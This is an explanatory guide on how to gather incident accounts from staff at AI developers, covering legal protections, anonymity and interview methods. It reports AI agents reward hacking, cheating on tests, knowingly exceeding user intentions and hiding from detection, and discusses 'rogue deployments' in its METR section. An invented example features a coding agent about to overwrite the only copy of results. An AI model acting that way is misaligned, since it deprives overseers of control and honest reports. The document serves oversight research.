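*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that designers of these systems have to make. The table shows how ASRS handles each choice and suggests what would change if the reporters were staff at a handful of AI developers.

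| Choice | ASRS | Staff at a few AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning, with a separate system for accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Staff, to a body that neither regulates nor competes with their employer |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security, since an agent that escapes a test may break into another company |
| Level of harm | Hazards and near misses | The same, once someone has defined an "accident" |
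| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, and the regulator waives penalties | Voluntary, and the employer waives discipline |
| Anonymity | NASA knows the name, then gives it up | The same, but with far fewer people to hide among |
| What follows a report | Alerts, a newsletter, a public database | Alerts, and much less detail in public |

Anonymity is the hardest part of NASA's aviation reporting system to copy. NASA removes both personal and company names, so any of thousands of pilots might have written a given report. With an AI developer's name removed, a report could still have come from only perhaps five companies, and a specialist may recognise which one from a description of its tools. Publishing a detailed account of a security weakness can also help attackers.

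For staff at AI developers, the waiver would have to come from someone other than the regulator. A pilot values the regulator's waiver because the regulator can suspend his licence. An engineer at an AI developer holds no licence and mostly fears her employer. A government promise not to fine the company would not stop it from dismissing her.

Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model suits AI, partly because a close copy struggled on the railways. NASA runs a similar system for the Federal Railroad Administration, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A reporting system for AI developers would face the same problem with far fewer members. If there were five companies, one refusal would remove a fifth of them. Competition also makes AI developers reluctant to share technical information. NASA tells railway staff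 that their system depends on a memorandum between the company, the unions and the regulator, and AI developers have almost no unions to negotiate one.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation proposed in 2026, would have companies share reports of AI incidents, mainly security ones. Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments could only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, and he does not want the company involved to decide alone what is safe to publish.

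SAFE was still open for comments in August 2026. TinyFish (2026), a software company, points out that the draft lists removing identities as a principle but does not yet put it into practice, and that it has no formal protection for companies that disclose. The draft also lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve, including records of human approvals. An engineer who approved a bad run could therefore have her decision on file without the protection a pilot gets. SAFE may help companies warn each other, but on these descriptions it offers little to an individual who wants to talk.

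### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect particular people who tell particular recipients about particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A voluntary research interview usually falls outside them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the state's AI transparency act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

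The law also lists who may receive the information.

| Who hears it | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| California's Attorney General, or a federal authority | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Someone with authority over her | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| An outside assessor, academic or journalist | Not listed |

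The engineer who stopped the agent in the earlier invented case would probably meet none of the conditions if she described the incident to an academic. Her job may not involve assessing critical risks, the loss of one customer's database is far from a catastrophe, and the academic is not on the list. When the law does apply, its protection is strong. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

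SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. That law covers reports of suspected violations of law, including information given to a public body conducting an investigation. An interview with a state investigator might therefore be protected, while the same interview with a university researcher would not be.

The EU's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former workers as well as current employees. It protects reports made within the company or to a competent authority and, under narrower conditions, disclosures to the public. A confidential research interview about a near miss falls into none of these categories. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate in 2025. As introduced, it covered reports to federal authorities,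 Congress and the employer, so it would not have covered such interviews either. Collectors should check the bill's current status before describing it as a protection.

Company policies have a similar limit. California law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and prohibits retaliation. These measures help staff who report a concern through the proper channel, but they don't release staff from confidentiality when a researcher asks about an incident.

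Hiring a law firm to conduct the interviews may keep the notes out of court. Homewood and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions protect communications between lawyers and their clients. However, the client is normally the company, which can give up that protection without asking the engineer, so the arrangement protects the employer better than the person who speaks.

### Learning without blame, and holding someone responsible

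The case for collecting accounts without blame is strongest for near misses. Investigators can find the damage an accident leaves, but the only evidence of a near miss may be the memory of the person responsible. A near miss has no victim to compensate, and punishing the person who describes it teaches everyone else to say nothing. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

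The argument against voluntary systems is that they let companies decide what the public learns. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers exploited vague rules about which documents on defects they had to hand over. Some denied that there were any defects, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults that regulators had identified. There is also evidence that compulsion works. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% when US states required companies to report security breaches to the Attorney General. Fear of exposure may have made the companies more careful. A reader replying to Accascina's essay on CircleID argued that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a report, while an AI oversight body that relied on volunteers would have no similar way to see incidents.

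The evidence for compulsion is mostly about companies, and the argument against blame is mostly about individuals, so a law can fine a developer for hiding an incident while forbidding it to punish the engineer who describes one. SB 53 already does roughly this. It sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers and gives some of their employees whistleblower protection.

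If a case against the company would depend on an engineer's account, she knows that her words could cost her employer money, and her employer has a reason to discourage interviews. Wei and Heim note that few systems try both to collect candid accounts and to enforce rules, because the two aims call for opposite designs, and they suggest separate systems. A collector who wants candid accounts should leave enforcement to regulators, who can use logs and compulsory reports. The drawback is that the collector will sometimes know about a breach of the rules that the regulator has missed. For that reason, a promise of no blame should have limits. Even ASRS offers no waiver for deliberate violations, and a collector should tell people beforehand which disclosures the promise doesn't cover.

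### What to settle before the first interview

Since the law leaves a gap, the collector should first get the employer's written agreement. It should release staff from their confidentiality terms for the interview, rule out punishment for honest mistakes they describe, and bar managers from asking who said what. If the employer refuses, the collector has to tell staff so and suggest they get their own legal advice before talking.

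The consent form should be short enough for people to read. One possible wording, to adapt with a lawyer, is:

> We want to hear about specific incidents that you took part in or saw. You can skip any question, stop at any time, and withdraw your account until [date]. We store your name separately from your account. Only [two names] can connect them, and they will destroy the link on [date]. We will not publish a detail unless at least ten people could have told us about it. You can check every passage that draws on your account before we release it. We cannot promise to keep our records from a court. If you tell us about an ongoing danger, we may have to warn someone, and we will follow the attached rule. Talking to us probably does not count as whistleblowing under the law, so it may not give you legal protection. Your employer [has / has not] agreed in writing not to punish you for taking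 part.

**Storing names.** Each account gets a random code, and the list that matches codes to names goes on a different system with different access. Neither the accounts nor the list should be on the employer's computers. Calendar invitations need the same care as names, and so do recordings, since colleagues will recognise a voice. As at NASA, the link between an account and a name should last only until the collector has finished asking follow-up questions and checking the account. The collector should set the deletion date at the start, because destroying records after a lawsuit has become likely may be illegal.

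Whether a detail is safe to publish depends on how many people could have supplied it, given everything else in the publication. In an invented example, describing a speaker as "an infrastructure engineer" leaves 40 possible people at the developer. Adding that the speaker was on call in March leaves eight, and adding the date of the incident leaves the two who were on duty that night. If the minimum is ten possible speakers, only the first description is safe to print.

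Someone who guesses at random among k people has a 1 in k chance of being right, so a minimum of ten people keeps that chance to at most 10%. But managers rarely have to guess at random. If they know that the collector interviewed only 5 of the 40 engineers, the chance rises to 20%. It's safer to count only the people the employer knows took part, or to interview enough of the team that taking part reveals little. Labels such as "Engineer 4" are also risky because they show which quotations came from the same person. Three quotations might each fit 20 people, but only one person may fit all three.

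**Review by the speaker.** NASA relies on experts to spot identifying details, and at an AI developer the best expert is often the speaker. She knows, for example, that only one person on her team uses a particular phrase, or that only one project had a certain bug. Because she may be tempted to make her own part in the story look better, the collector should ask her only to correct errors and mark identifying details, and should keep the original version until the agreed deletion date.

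**Ongoing danger.** Sooner or later, someone will describe a problem that nobody has fixed. Suppose the engineer mentions that agents can still delete live customer databases without approval. The collector needs a rule that both of them have seen in advance, such as this one:

1. The rule applies when a serious danger is continuing and the people who could stop it don't know about it or aren't acting.
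2. The collector tells the speaker at once that the rule may apply, and asks whether she has reported the danger or is willing to.
3. Two named people decide within 24 hours whether to issue a warning.
4. The warning describes the danger and leaves out the speaker, the interview and anything else that points to her.
5. If the developer does not respond by a set deadline, the collector goes to an outside authority.

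The second step partly benefits the speaker. If she is a covered employee and the danger is grave enough, SB 53 protects her when she reports it to her manager or the Attorney General, but not when she only tells the collector. For the last step, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, which would include a collector. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include, for instance, deaths or injuries after a loss of control and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not what happened to the engineer's databases. For lesser dangers, the collector may be able to turn only to the developer's board or the customers at risk, so the agreement with the employer should name a contact outside the team's management.

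If only two people knew about a problem, a warning to the developer can reveal who spoke even if it leaves out her name. Before sending the warning, the collector should tell her about this risk and ask whether a log or a routine test could reveal the same problem. If so, the warning need not rely on her account.

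## Conducting the interview

Once the employer has signed the agreement and the speaker has read the consent form, the collector can start asking questions. Two established methods suit these interviews. The critical incident technique is a way to collect and classify many accounts of specific events that affected an outcome. The critical decision method is a longer interview that goes through one difficult event several times to recover what the person noticed, expected and decided. A collector who asks each person about three incidents, as suggested earlier, can combine the methods by covering two incidents briefly and spending most of the interview on the third.

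### The critical incident technique

Flanagan divided the technique into five steps:

1. State the aim of the activity under study.
2. Decide who will report, and on what kinds of event.
3. Collect the accounts.
4. Sort them into categories.
5. Report the findings.

The aim comes first because an event is critical only if it clearly helped or hindered what people were trying to achieve. In *The Critical Incident Technique*, a guide for counselling researchers, Lorette Woolsey (1986) describes defining the aim as one of the harder steps. When she studied close friendships, the experts she consulted told her that the purpose of these friendships was "social support". That was too vague to help anyone identify relevant events, so she asked about incidents that had strengthened or deepened the bond between two friends. "Running agents safely" is also too vague, but an engineer can compare her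 memories with a specific aim such as "agents change live data only with approval".

*Critical Incidents* (Spencer-Oatey, 2013) collects Flanagan's definitions of the term. In one, he limits it to outstandingly effective or ineffective behaviour because he thought people identify extremes more accurately than anything near the average. The paper also quotes the education researcher David Tripp, who took nearly the opposite view. He thought most critical incidents were commonplace events that become critical only when somebody works out what they indicate. Tripp has a point about AI developers, since an alert that everyone acknowledges without reading is commonplace but can still be a critical incident. But Flanagan's definition includes effective behaviour, which is easy to forget when the subject is safety, and an engineer who caught a fault in time has as much to describe as one who missed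 it.

*The critical incident technique and nursing care quality research* (Kemppainen, 2000) says that a usable account describes the situation that led to the incident, what the main person in it did, and what happened as a result. The list comes from a 1997 guide by Anderson and Wilson. Readers need the situation to understand why the person acted as they did, and the result to judge whether the action worked. "I had to kill an agent last week" contains only the action, so the interviewer needs to ask for the situation and the result.

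Flanagan's wartime question about vertigo is still a good model for an opening. He asked pilots to recall one time in combat when they themselves had become disoriented or had strong vertigo, and then to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt that brought on the experience". The pilot has to choose one occasion, it has to be his own, and he starts with what reached his senses before anyone asks him to explain it. For the question about destructive commands, a version for AI developers might be:

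> Think of the most recent time since the March release when an agent issued, or was about to issue, a command that would have changed live data without approval. What led up to it? What exactly did you do? What happened then?

Woolsey's interviewers first asked people to recall a period when they and a friend had been especially close, and what was going on at the time. Then they asked for the incident, checked that it met the study's criteria, asked how it had affected the friendship, and asked whether there were others. Most people needed little prompting after the first few incidents. In another study, she sent people the questions several days ahead so they could think about them.

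She also tested her wording on a few people first, which is worth spending an afternoon on. Her draft referred to "your best friend", which irritated some of the men because they didn't have one. At an AI developer, the word "incident" might cause trouble. In many software teams, an incident is something with a ticket and a severity level, so an engineer could truthfully answer that she hadn't had any.

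Flanagan measured the size of a study in incidents, not people. He thought a simple activity might need 100 and a complex one as many as 4,000, and that collection could stop once another 100 incidents added only two or three new kinds of behaviour. Like all saturation rules, this one provides little information about rare failures. Most studies of AI developers also could not apply it, because a few dozen interviews might produce only a hundred incidents in all.

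Sorting the incidents unavoidably takes judgement, as Flanagan admitted. The categories should depend on how the developer will use them. It makes sense to group incidents by what the agent could access if the aim is to redesign permissions, or by what the person noticed if the aim is to train on-call staff. Woolsey sorted her cards into piles, found that the result lacked depth, and started again after adding the background and immediate lead-up to each card. An interviewer who doesn't collect these details can't add them later.

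### The critical decision method

An account with all three parts can still leave out how the person knew what to do. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* says he developed an interview procedure for finding this out with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in 1988, during a project on fireground commanders (the officers in charge at a fire) for the US Army Research Institute. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published the procedure in 1989. It applies to real, non-routine events that required expertise, and an interview usually takes one to two hours.

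**Selecting the event.** The interviewer looks for an incident in which the speaker's judgement changed what happened. An engineer who only watched an agent crash and restart by itself has little to explain. Each person describes three incidents, and the best choice is usually the one in which they made the most decisions.

The speaker recounts the event from beginning to end without interruption while the interviewer takes notes. Police officers do something similar with witnesses. In the College of Policing's *Witnesses own words and open questioning*, officers consistently said they would begin with open questions, though their style after that depended on the circumstances. One officer reads the call log beforehand to know roughly what the incident is about, and steps in only when a witness has wandered off the subject. Keeping quiet is hard when the speaker skips something important,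 but an early question shows her what the interviewer cares about, and she may shape the rest of her account around it.

The interviewer now builds a timeline by telling the story back while the speaker corrects it. Together they put the events in order, with clock times where they can, and mark the decision points, where the speaker chose between actions or her understanding of the situation changed. It can be hard to say where the timeline should start. Cope and Watts, quoted by Spencer-Oatey, interviewed six entrepreneurs and found that a critical incident was often a problem that had been building for a long time before it erupted. An incident with an AI agent may likewise begin weeks before the run, when somebody gave the agent broader permissions, so it helps to ask, "When could this first have gone differently?"

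**Probing.** The interviewer goes back to each decision point and asks what the speaker was noticing, expecting and trying to do. This takes up most of the interview. The table adapts the method's usual probes for work involving AI agents. The interviewer doesn't ask all of them at every point.

| Topic | Question | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What were you seeing at that moment? | Signs that the speaker noticed, including ones that trigger no alert |
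| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? | Her idea of normal, which made the event look odd |
| Understanding | If a colleague had taken over at that minute, what would you have told them? | What she believed then, before she knew the outcome |
| Goals | What were you trying to get done? | Competing pressures, such as a late release |
| Past cases | Did it remind you of anything? | Earlier incidents, often ones that nobody reported |
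| Options | What else did you think of doing? | Actions that she nearly took and no log contains |
| Basis | How did you settle on that? | Rules of thumb |
| Missing information | What did you want to know and couldn't find out? | Gaps in tools and documents |
| Time | How long did you think you had? | The reason for a shortcut |

**What-if questions.** Finally, the interviewer changes one detail of the incident and asks what the speaker would have done. A question such as "What if the alert had come an hour later?" can show which part of the situation her decision depended on. The answers are judgements about events that never happened, so the collector should file them, like forecasts, separately from the account.

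### An invented example: the early write lock

Ruth is an on-call engineer at an AI developer. One night she stops an internal coding agent that is about to overwrite the only copy of a set of evaluation results, because she happens to look at a dashboard. Ruth, the agent and everything else in this example are invented. Three weeks later an interviewer asks her to tell the story from the start, and she says:

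"I was on call on the Tuesday. I happened to look at the dashboard and saw that one of the coding agents was about to overwrite the only copy of the results from the big evaluation, so I cut off its access. We got lucky. People give these agents far too much access."

This would pass as a critical incident account. It has a situation, an action and a result, plus an opinion the interviewer can set aside. A reader would probably conclude that the dashboard showed the danger and that the developer should tighten permissions.

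To build the timeline, the interviewer uses the agent's run log and repeats the story back to the staff member, for example, "So at about ten past eleven you saw that it was going to overwrite the results."

"No," says Ruth. "I only found that out afterwards, from its transcript. All I saw was that it had locked the folder for writing."

That corrects an important point in the first version, where Ruth had mixed what she learned later with what she saw at the time. People do this easily once they know the outcome. Using the log, the two of them work out that the agent started at 11:04, took the lock at 11:10 and lost its access at 11:13. Ruth read the transcript at about 11:30. The two decision points are when she decided that something was wrong and when she decided to act without asking anyone.

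The interviewer takes the first. "What was it about the lock that caught your eye?"

"It was too early. The row was green and everything."

"What would you have expected to see six minutes in?"

"Nothing. It has to load the model before it can score a single question, so there's nothing to write for the first half hour."

"And what did you take it to mean?"

"That it was doing a quick test run first, and the test was pointed at the real folder. I've done that myself."

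Ruth's tacit knowledge is that an early write means a misdirected test, and that a green row means only that the program is still running. Neither fact is in the guide for on-call staff, and she hadn't thought of either as knowledge. She has also mentioned a second incident, her own, which the interviewer notes for later.

At the second decision point, the interviewer asks Ruth what else she considered doing. "Messaging the person who'd started it," she says. "But he was asleep, and there wasn't another copy."

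"How did you know that?"

There is a pause. "Because I'd switched off the nightly copying. Two weeks before. We'd run out of space."

Ruth has just described her own part in the danger, which she probably wouldn't have done without the employer's written promise. Her account also explains why she acted so quickly, since with a second copy she could have let the agent finish and restored the files in the morning. The interviewer says "Thank you, that helps", and asks what she knew about the storage problem at the time. Asking why she had told nobody would be a mistake at this point.

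Last come the what-if questions. "Suppose the lock had appeared at a quarter to twelve."

"Then I'd have thought it was fine."

"And if someone else had been on call?"

"Tom started in August. He'd have seen a green row."

The developer now has better options than the first version would have given it. It could add an alert for any job that writes before the model has loaded. But Ruth's answer about a quarter to twelve suggests that the alert would miss an overwrite at the usual time. Test runs therefore need a separate folder as well, and someone has to turn the copying back on. Ruth's complaint about access may still be right. She is guessing about Tom, so the collector could show him a similar dashboard and ask what he makes of it.

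### Questions that fail

"Why didn't you check whether there was a backup?" is the question most likely to ruin an interview like Ruth's. It implies that she should obviously have checked at 11:12, but that is obvious only to someone who knows what happened at 11:30. She is likely to respond by defending herself. The interviewer can get the same information by asking what she knew about the copies at that point and what she considered doing. If she never mentions a backup, the interviewer can ask near the end whether she thought of one, and mark the answer as prompted.

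A leading question suggests its own answer. If an interviewer asks "Was the dashboard confusing?", an obliging engineer can agree even if she didn't find it confusing, and the account will then be wrong. "What did you make of the dashboard?" lets her give her own view. Sometimes a single word is leading. An interviewer who calls the event "the permissions failure" has already chosen a cause. Every interviewer occasionally asks a leading question by mistake, and the best remedy is to ask for an example straight away ("What on the screen made it confusing?") and to note in the transcript who used the leading word first.

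Requests for general views, such as "Do your agents have too much access?", produce opinions, but requests for a specific event can too. Kemppainen and her colleagues asked hospital patients with HIV/AIDS to think of a time when a nurse had treated them well or not well. One man replied, "They're all OK. Nothing stands out." His answers stayed just as general after prompting, and the researchers left them out of the study. With engineers, it often helps to narrow the period and ask about things they did, for example "Which runs did you stop on your last on-call shift?" The interviewer should accept that some people will still have nothing to tell, because someone who feels obliged to produce an incident may partly invent one.

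### Whether people know their own reasons

Even a well-phrased question about reasons may get a false answer from an honest person. The best-known argument for this is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as the knit and the weave. Nobody cited the position, and when the researchers asked whether it might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

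Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, people explain themselves by working out a plausible cause from what they believe about the world, much as an onlooker would. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

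If that holds for engineers, Ruth may have formed the theory "It was too early" afterwards. Perhaps she was nervous about that folder because she had switched off the copying, and she would have cut off any agent that touched it.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they were paying attention to, either as they do a task or very soon afterwards, because that information is still in short-term memory. They go wrong when asked about things they never attended to, or when asked to explain, because then they have to infer an answer. The stocking experiment fits this account well. The effect of position showed up only when Nisbett and Wilson compared many shoppers, so no single shopper could have observed it, and a question about causes invited her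 to guess.

The two papers disagree less about how to interview than their titles suggest. Both give reason to trust "I saw that the folder was locked" more than "I cut off its access because the lock was early". That is a good reason to ask mostly about cues, expectations and options, and to ask "why" sparingly. But Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports is strongest for those given within minutes, and Ruth is talking three weeks later. However carefully the interviewer asks, what she says about her attention at 11:12 is partly reconstruction.

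The collector can also test some of the reasons people give. If Ruth does treat early locks as a warning, the logs may show her stopping other jobs for the same reason, in folders that had a second copy. A reason that predicts what she did on other nights is more credible than one that fits only the night of the incident.

### Asking with the work on the screen

In *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design*, Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues (2026) adapted the critical incident technique to study work with AI. In May and June 2025, they interviewed 13 university instructors who had changed their courses because students were using AI tools. After three background questions, the interviewer asked each instructor to share on screen the materials from a memorable assignment, assessment or moment involving AI, and to explain how they had wanted students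 to use AI. This took up most of the interview.

Lau and colleagues asked about a particular event because they wanted to know what instructors had done rather than what they would have liked to do. They expected vivid experiences to bring out more relevant detail, and they told instructors that "memorable" could include failures. The materials gave the interviewer and instructor something concrete to discuss. After each line of questioning, the interviewer asked for a broader reflection to keep instructors from getting lost in the details of an assignment. The questions were neutral and free of jargon, and the interviewer named no particular AI tool unless the instructor brought it up first.

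The design is sensible, and an interviewer at an AI developer could do the same with a run log, a chat thread or a screenshot of the dashboard. Lau and colleagues ran no interviews without the materials, so the study can't show how much they helped. The interviewees had also been chosen because they had already made substantial changes to their courses, and they presumably liked talking about them. An engineer describing a near miss may be less forthcoming.

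When the interview is about an incident, it is safer to hear the person's uninterrupted account first and then open the log for the timeline. A log shows how the incident ended, unlike an instructor's assignment, which looks the same before and after the interview. If Ruth had reread the agent's transcript before she began, she might never have separated what she saw at 11:12 from what she learned at 11:30. The collector should also agree with the employer beforehand on which materials can be shown on screen, since a transcript may contain customer data or unreleased work.

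### How well the two methods work

Woolsey writes that researchers have shown the critical incident technique to be reliable and valid. She cites a 1964 study by Bengt-Erik Andersson and Stig-Göran Nilsson, who collected about 1,800 incidents concerning the managers of Swedish grocery shops. They checked, among other things, whether the collection method affected the results and whether further incidents still added new categories, and their conclusion was favourable. But these checks test whether the list of categories is stable, and a list can be stable even if many of the accounts behind it are mistaken, particularly if people tend to make the same mistakes.

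Flanagan judged the accuracy of individual accounts by their detail, taking full and precise ones as accurate and vague ones as possibly wrong. Vagueness is a warning, but it is much less safe to treat precision as a sign of accuracy, because people can be precise about things they worked out later. Ruth's first version, for example, was quite precise about what she saw.

The technique's main advantage is breadth. Kemppainen describes a 1993 survey in which Rubin asked patients at six hospitals to describe their most memorable experience in a sentence or two. 3,868 patients answered, and nearly 47% of the responses concerned how staff communicated with patients and treated them personally. A hospital could learn from these answers where to look, but not what a good nurse notices.

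In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to interview nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before tests confirmed it. The nurses tended to cite intuition or experience when asked in general how they knew, but when they went through specific cases they named concrete signs, some of which were missing from the nursing literature of the time. Interviews can only suggest such signs, and clinical data are needed to show which ones predict infection.

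The reliability of the method is harder to establish. The same person might not tell the same story again, and two interviewers might not find the same decision points in it. An interviewer who expects to find hidden expertise can also keep probing until the speaker claims expertise they may not have. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the studies that had compared ways of drawing out expert knowledge, and included cautionary tales along with its recommendations. Perhaps the closest precedent for AI developers is *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, which describes and criticises the use of the method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems. Debugging has much in common with working out what an agent is doing, but it doesn't usually carry the same risk to the speaker's job.

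Two people can make a modest check with little effort by listening separately to the same recording, marking the decision points, and comparing their marks. If they agree on few of them, the fault is probably in the interview or in their definition of a decision point. The check is best done after the first few interviews, so that any fault is found before many more are conducted.

### The interviewer

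Kemppainen holds that the interviewer has to know the aims of the job and be able to judge its results. At an AI developer, that means being able to read a run log and knowing roughly how an evaluation works and what on-call staff are supposed to do. An interviewer who had never heard of a write lock would have missed Ruth's most important remark or interrupted her for a long explanation.

An interviewer can also know too much and fill in gaps without noticing. An engineer from Ruth's own team would know that models take half an hour to load, so he might never ask what she expected to see. Shared vocabulary can also hide differences. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Depending on their discipline,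 some treated red teaming as open exploration and others as a classification task, so two people could both say "we red-teamed it" about very different work. It's worth asking what such words mean on the speaker's team, even at the risk of looking ignorant.

A good arrangement is to send a trained interviewer and an engineer from outside the speaker's team and line of management. The interviewer asks most of the questions, while the engineer follows the technical details and speaks up when something doesn't make sense. But two strangers are more intimidating than one, so the speaker should be able to refuse the engineer.

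Interviewers need practice, and so do the people who process the recordings. Woolsey had three research assistants extract the incidents from the same interview independently, compared their work with her own, and repeated this until all three consistently found the same incidents. For the critical decision method, the hardest skill to learn is probably staying silent, followed by asking about what the speaker has just said instead of reading the next question on the sheet.

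The length of the interview depends on the method. Kemppainen puts a critical incident interview at 15 or 20 minutes, and kept her own to between 10 and 15 because the patients were very ill. Lau and colleagues took 45 to 60 minutes. For three incidents at an AI developer, a reasonable plan is 90 minutes, with 15 for each of the two brief accounts and an hour for the one covered in depth. An hour is short for the critical decision method, so the interviewer should probe two or three decision points thoroughly and leave the others. It is unwise to interview someone who has just come off a night shift, or who is on call and may have to leave halfway through.

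Recording the interview helps a lot. Woolsey preferred to work from the tapes because tone of voice, which a transcript loses, sometimes made an incident clearer. In the study of programming instructors, the interviewer took timestamped notes, a second researcher took separate notes from the recording, and the two then compared their notes.

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) shows what a study loses when its interviews aren't recorded. In calls of 10 to 30 minutes, one employee of a software company interviewed colleagues about their use of AI, and the analysis covers 98 of these interviews. The critical incident technique inspired a question about a recent concrete task, though Verì does not claim to have applied the technique in full. The interviewer made no recording, sometimes paraphrased or condensed answers while typing them, and did not send the summaries back to the interviewees.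 As a result, Verì can't quote anyone word for word. One note describes a recurring automated workflow but doesn't consistently specify what the AI did, where a person had to approve it, or how anyone stepped in. Such gaps may not matter much in a survey of how often people use AI, but incident accounts are collected mostly for these details.

Some speakers will refuse to be recorded, and given the risks they run, the interviewers shouldn't press them. In that case the second interviewer can write down the answers at the decision points word for word and take only brief notes on the rest. Before the speaker leaves, the interviewers should read the timeline back to her. She will usually correct something, and they should keep both versions.

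## Written reports, questionnaires, group reviews and AI interviewers

A 90-minute interview with two interviewers takes four and a half person-hours, not counting analysis. No AI developer could interview all its technical staff that way every quarter, and many incidents don't warrant it. The alternatives reach more people or collect accounts sooner after an event, but with most of them nobody can ask "How did you know that?" at the right moment.

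### Written reports and the forms behind them

A written report takes perhaps 15 minutes, and people can write it the same night, while they still remember what was on the screen. Follow-up questions are possible only if the form includes the reporter's name, as NASA's aviation reports do until an analyst has finished processing them.

The design of the form affects the story. Ruth, the invented engineer who stopped an agent from overwriting the only copy of some evaluation results, might fill in a typical form like this:

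| Field | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | Low |
| Customer impact | None |
| Cause (choose one) | Excessive permissions |
| How detected | Dashboard |
| Action taken | Revoked agent's access |

Each entry is defensible, but the completed form is misleading because it leaves out the early write lock that alerted her and the nightly copying she had switched off. The form also made her rate and explain the event before describing it. A blank page could produce too little detail, because at midnight she might write only "Agent nearly overwrote eval results, killed it, all fine."

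Fixed fields can bring out things that people wouldn't think to write down. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe asking people what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. Of those given a list, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves", but fewer than 5% of those who answered in their own words gave that answer. A field with the question "Was any safeguard switched off at the time?" could work the same way, and might well have caught Ruth's missing copies.

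People tend to overlook causes that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with several branches removed, including the ignition. Based on the first group's answers, "other" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. An "Other" box at the end of a list of causes is therefore a poor way to catch causes the form's designer forgot.

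A sensible form starts by asking the person to describe the event in their own words, with a few questions about what led up to it, what they expected and what they did. It then has boxes for facts such as the date, the system and any safeguards that were off. The collector can work out the causes later, from many reports at once.

### Questionnaires and METR's Frontier Risk Report

A questionnaire puts the same questions to many people or organisations, so a collector can compare the answers. METR sent one to whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this trial exercise, which covered the month from 16 February. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

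Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model produces as it works). Testing could show what the agents were able to do, but METR also needed to know how the companies used and monitored them. It used a questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and also interviewed staff. Charnock and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who told METR that the company had defended against reward hacks, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task, mainly by strengthening training environments. The quote is helpful background on the company's practice, but it doesn't describe a particular event.

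METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew its incidents from public documents such as system cards (the reports that companies publish about new models), private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. It charts the incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intentions and how much it did to avoid detection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the total as 44. Like the error counts in Edmondson's hospital study, this total can't be used for rankings, because the companies decided for themselves what to report privately.

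METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving any of its non-public information for the report.

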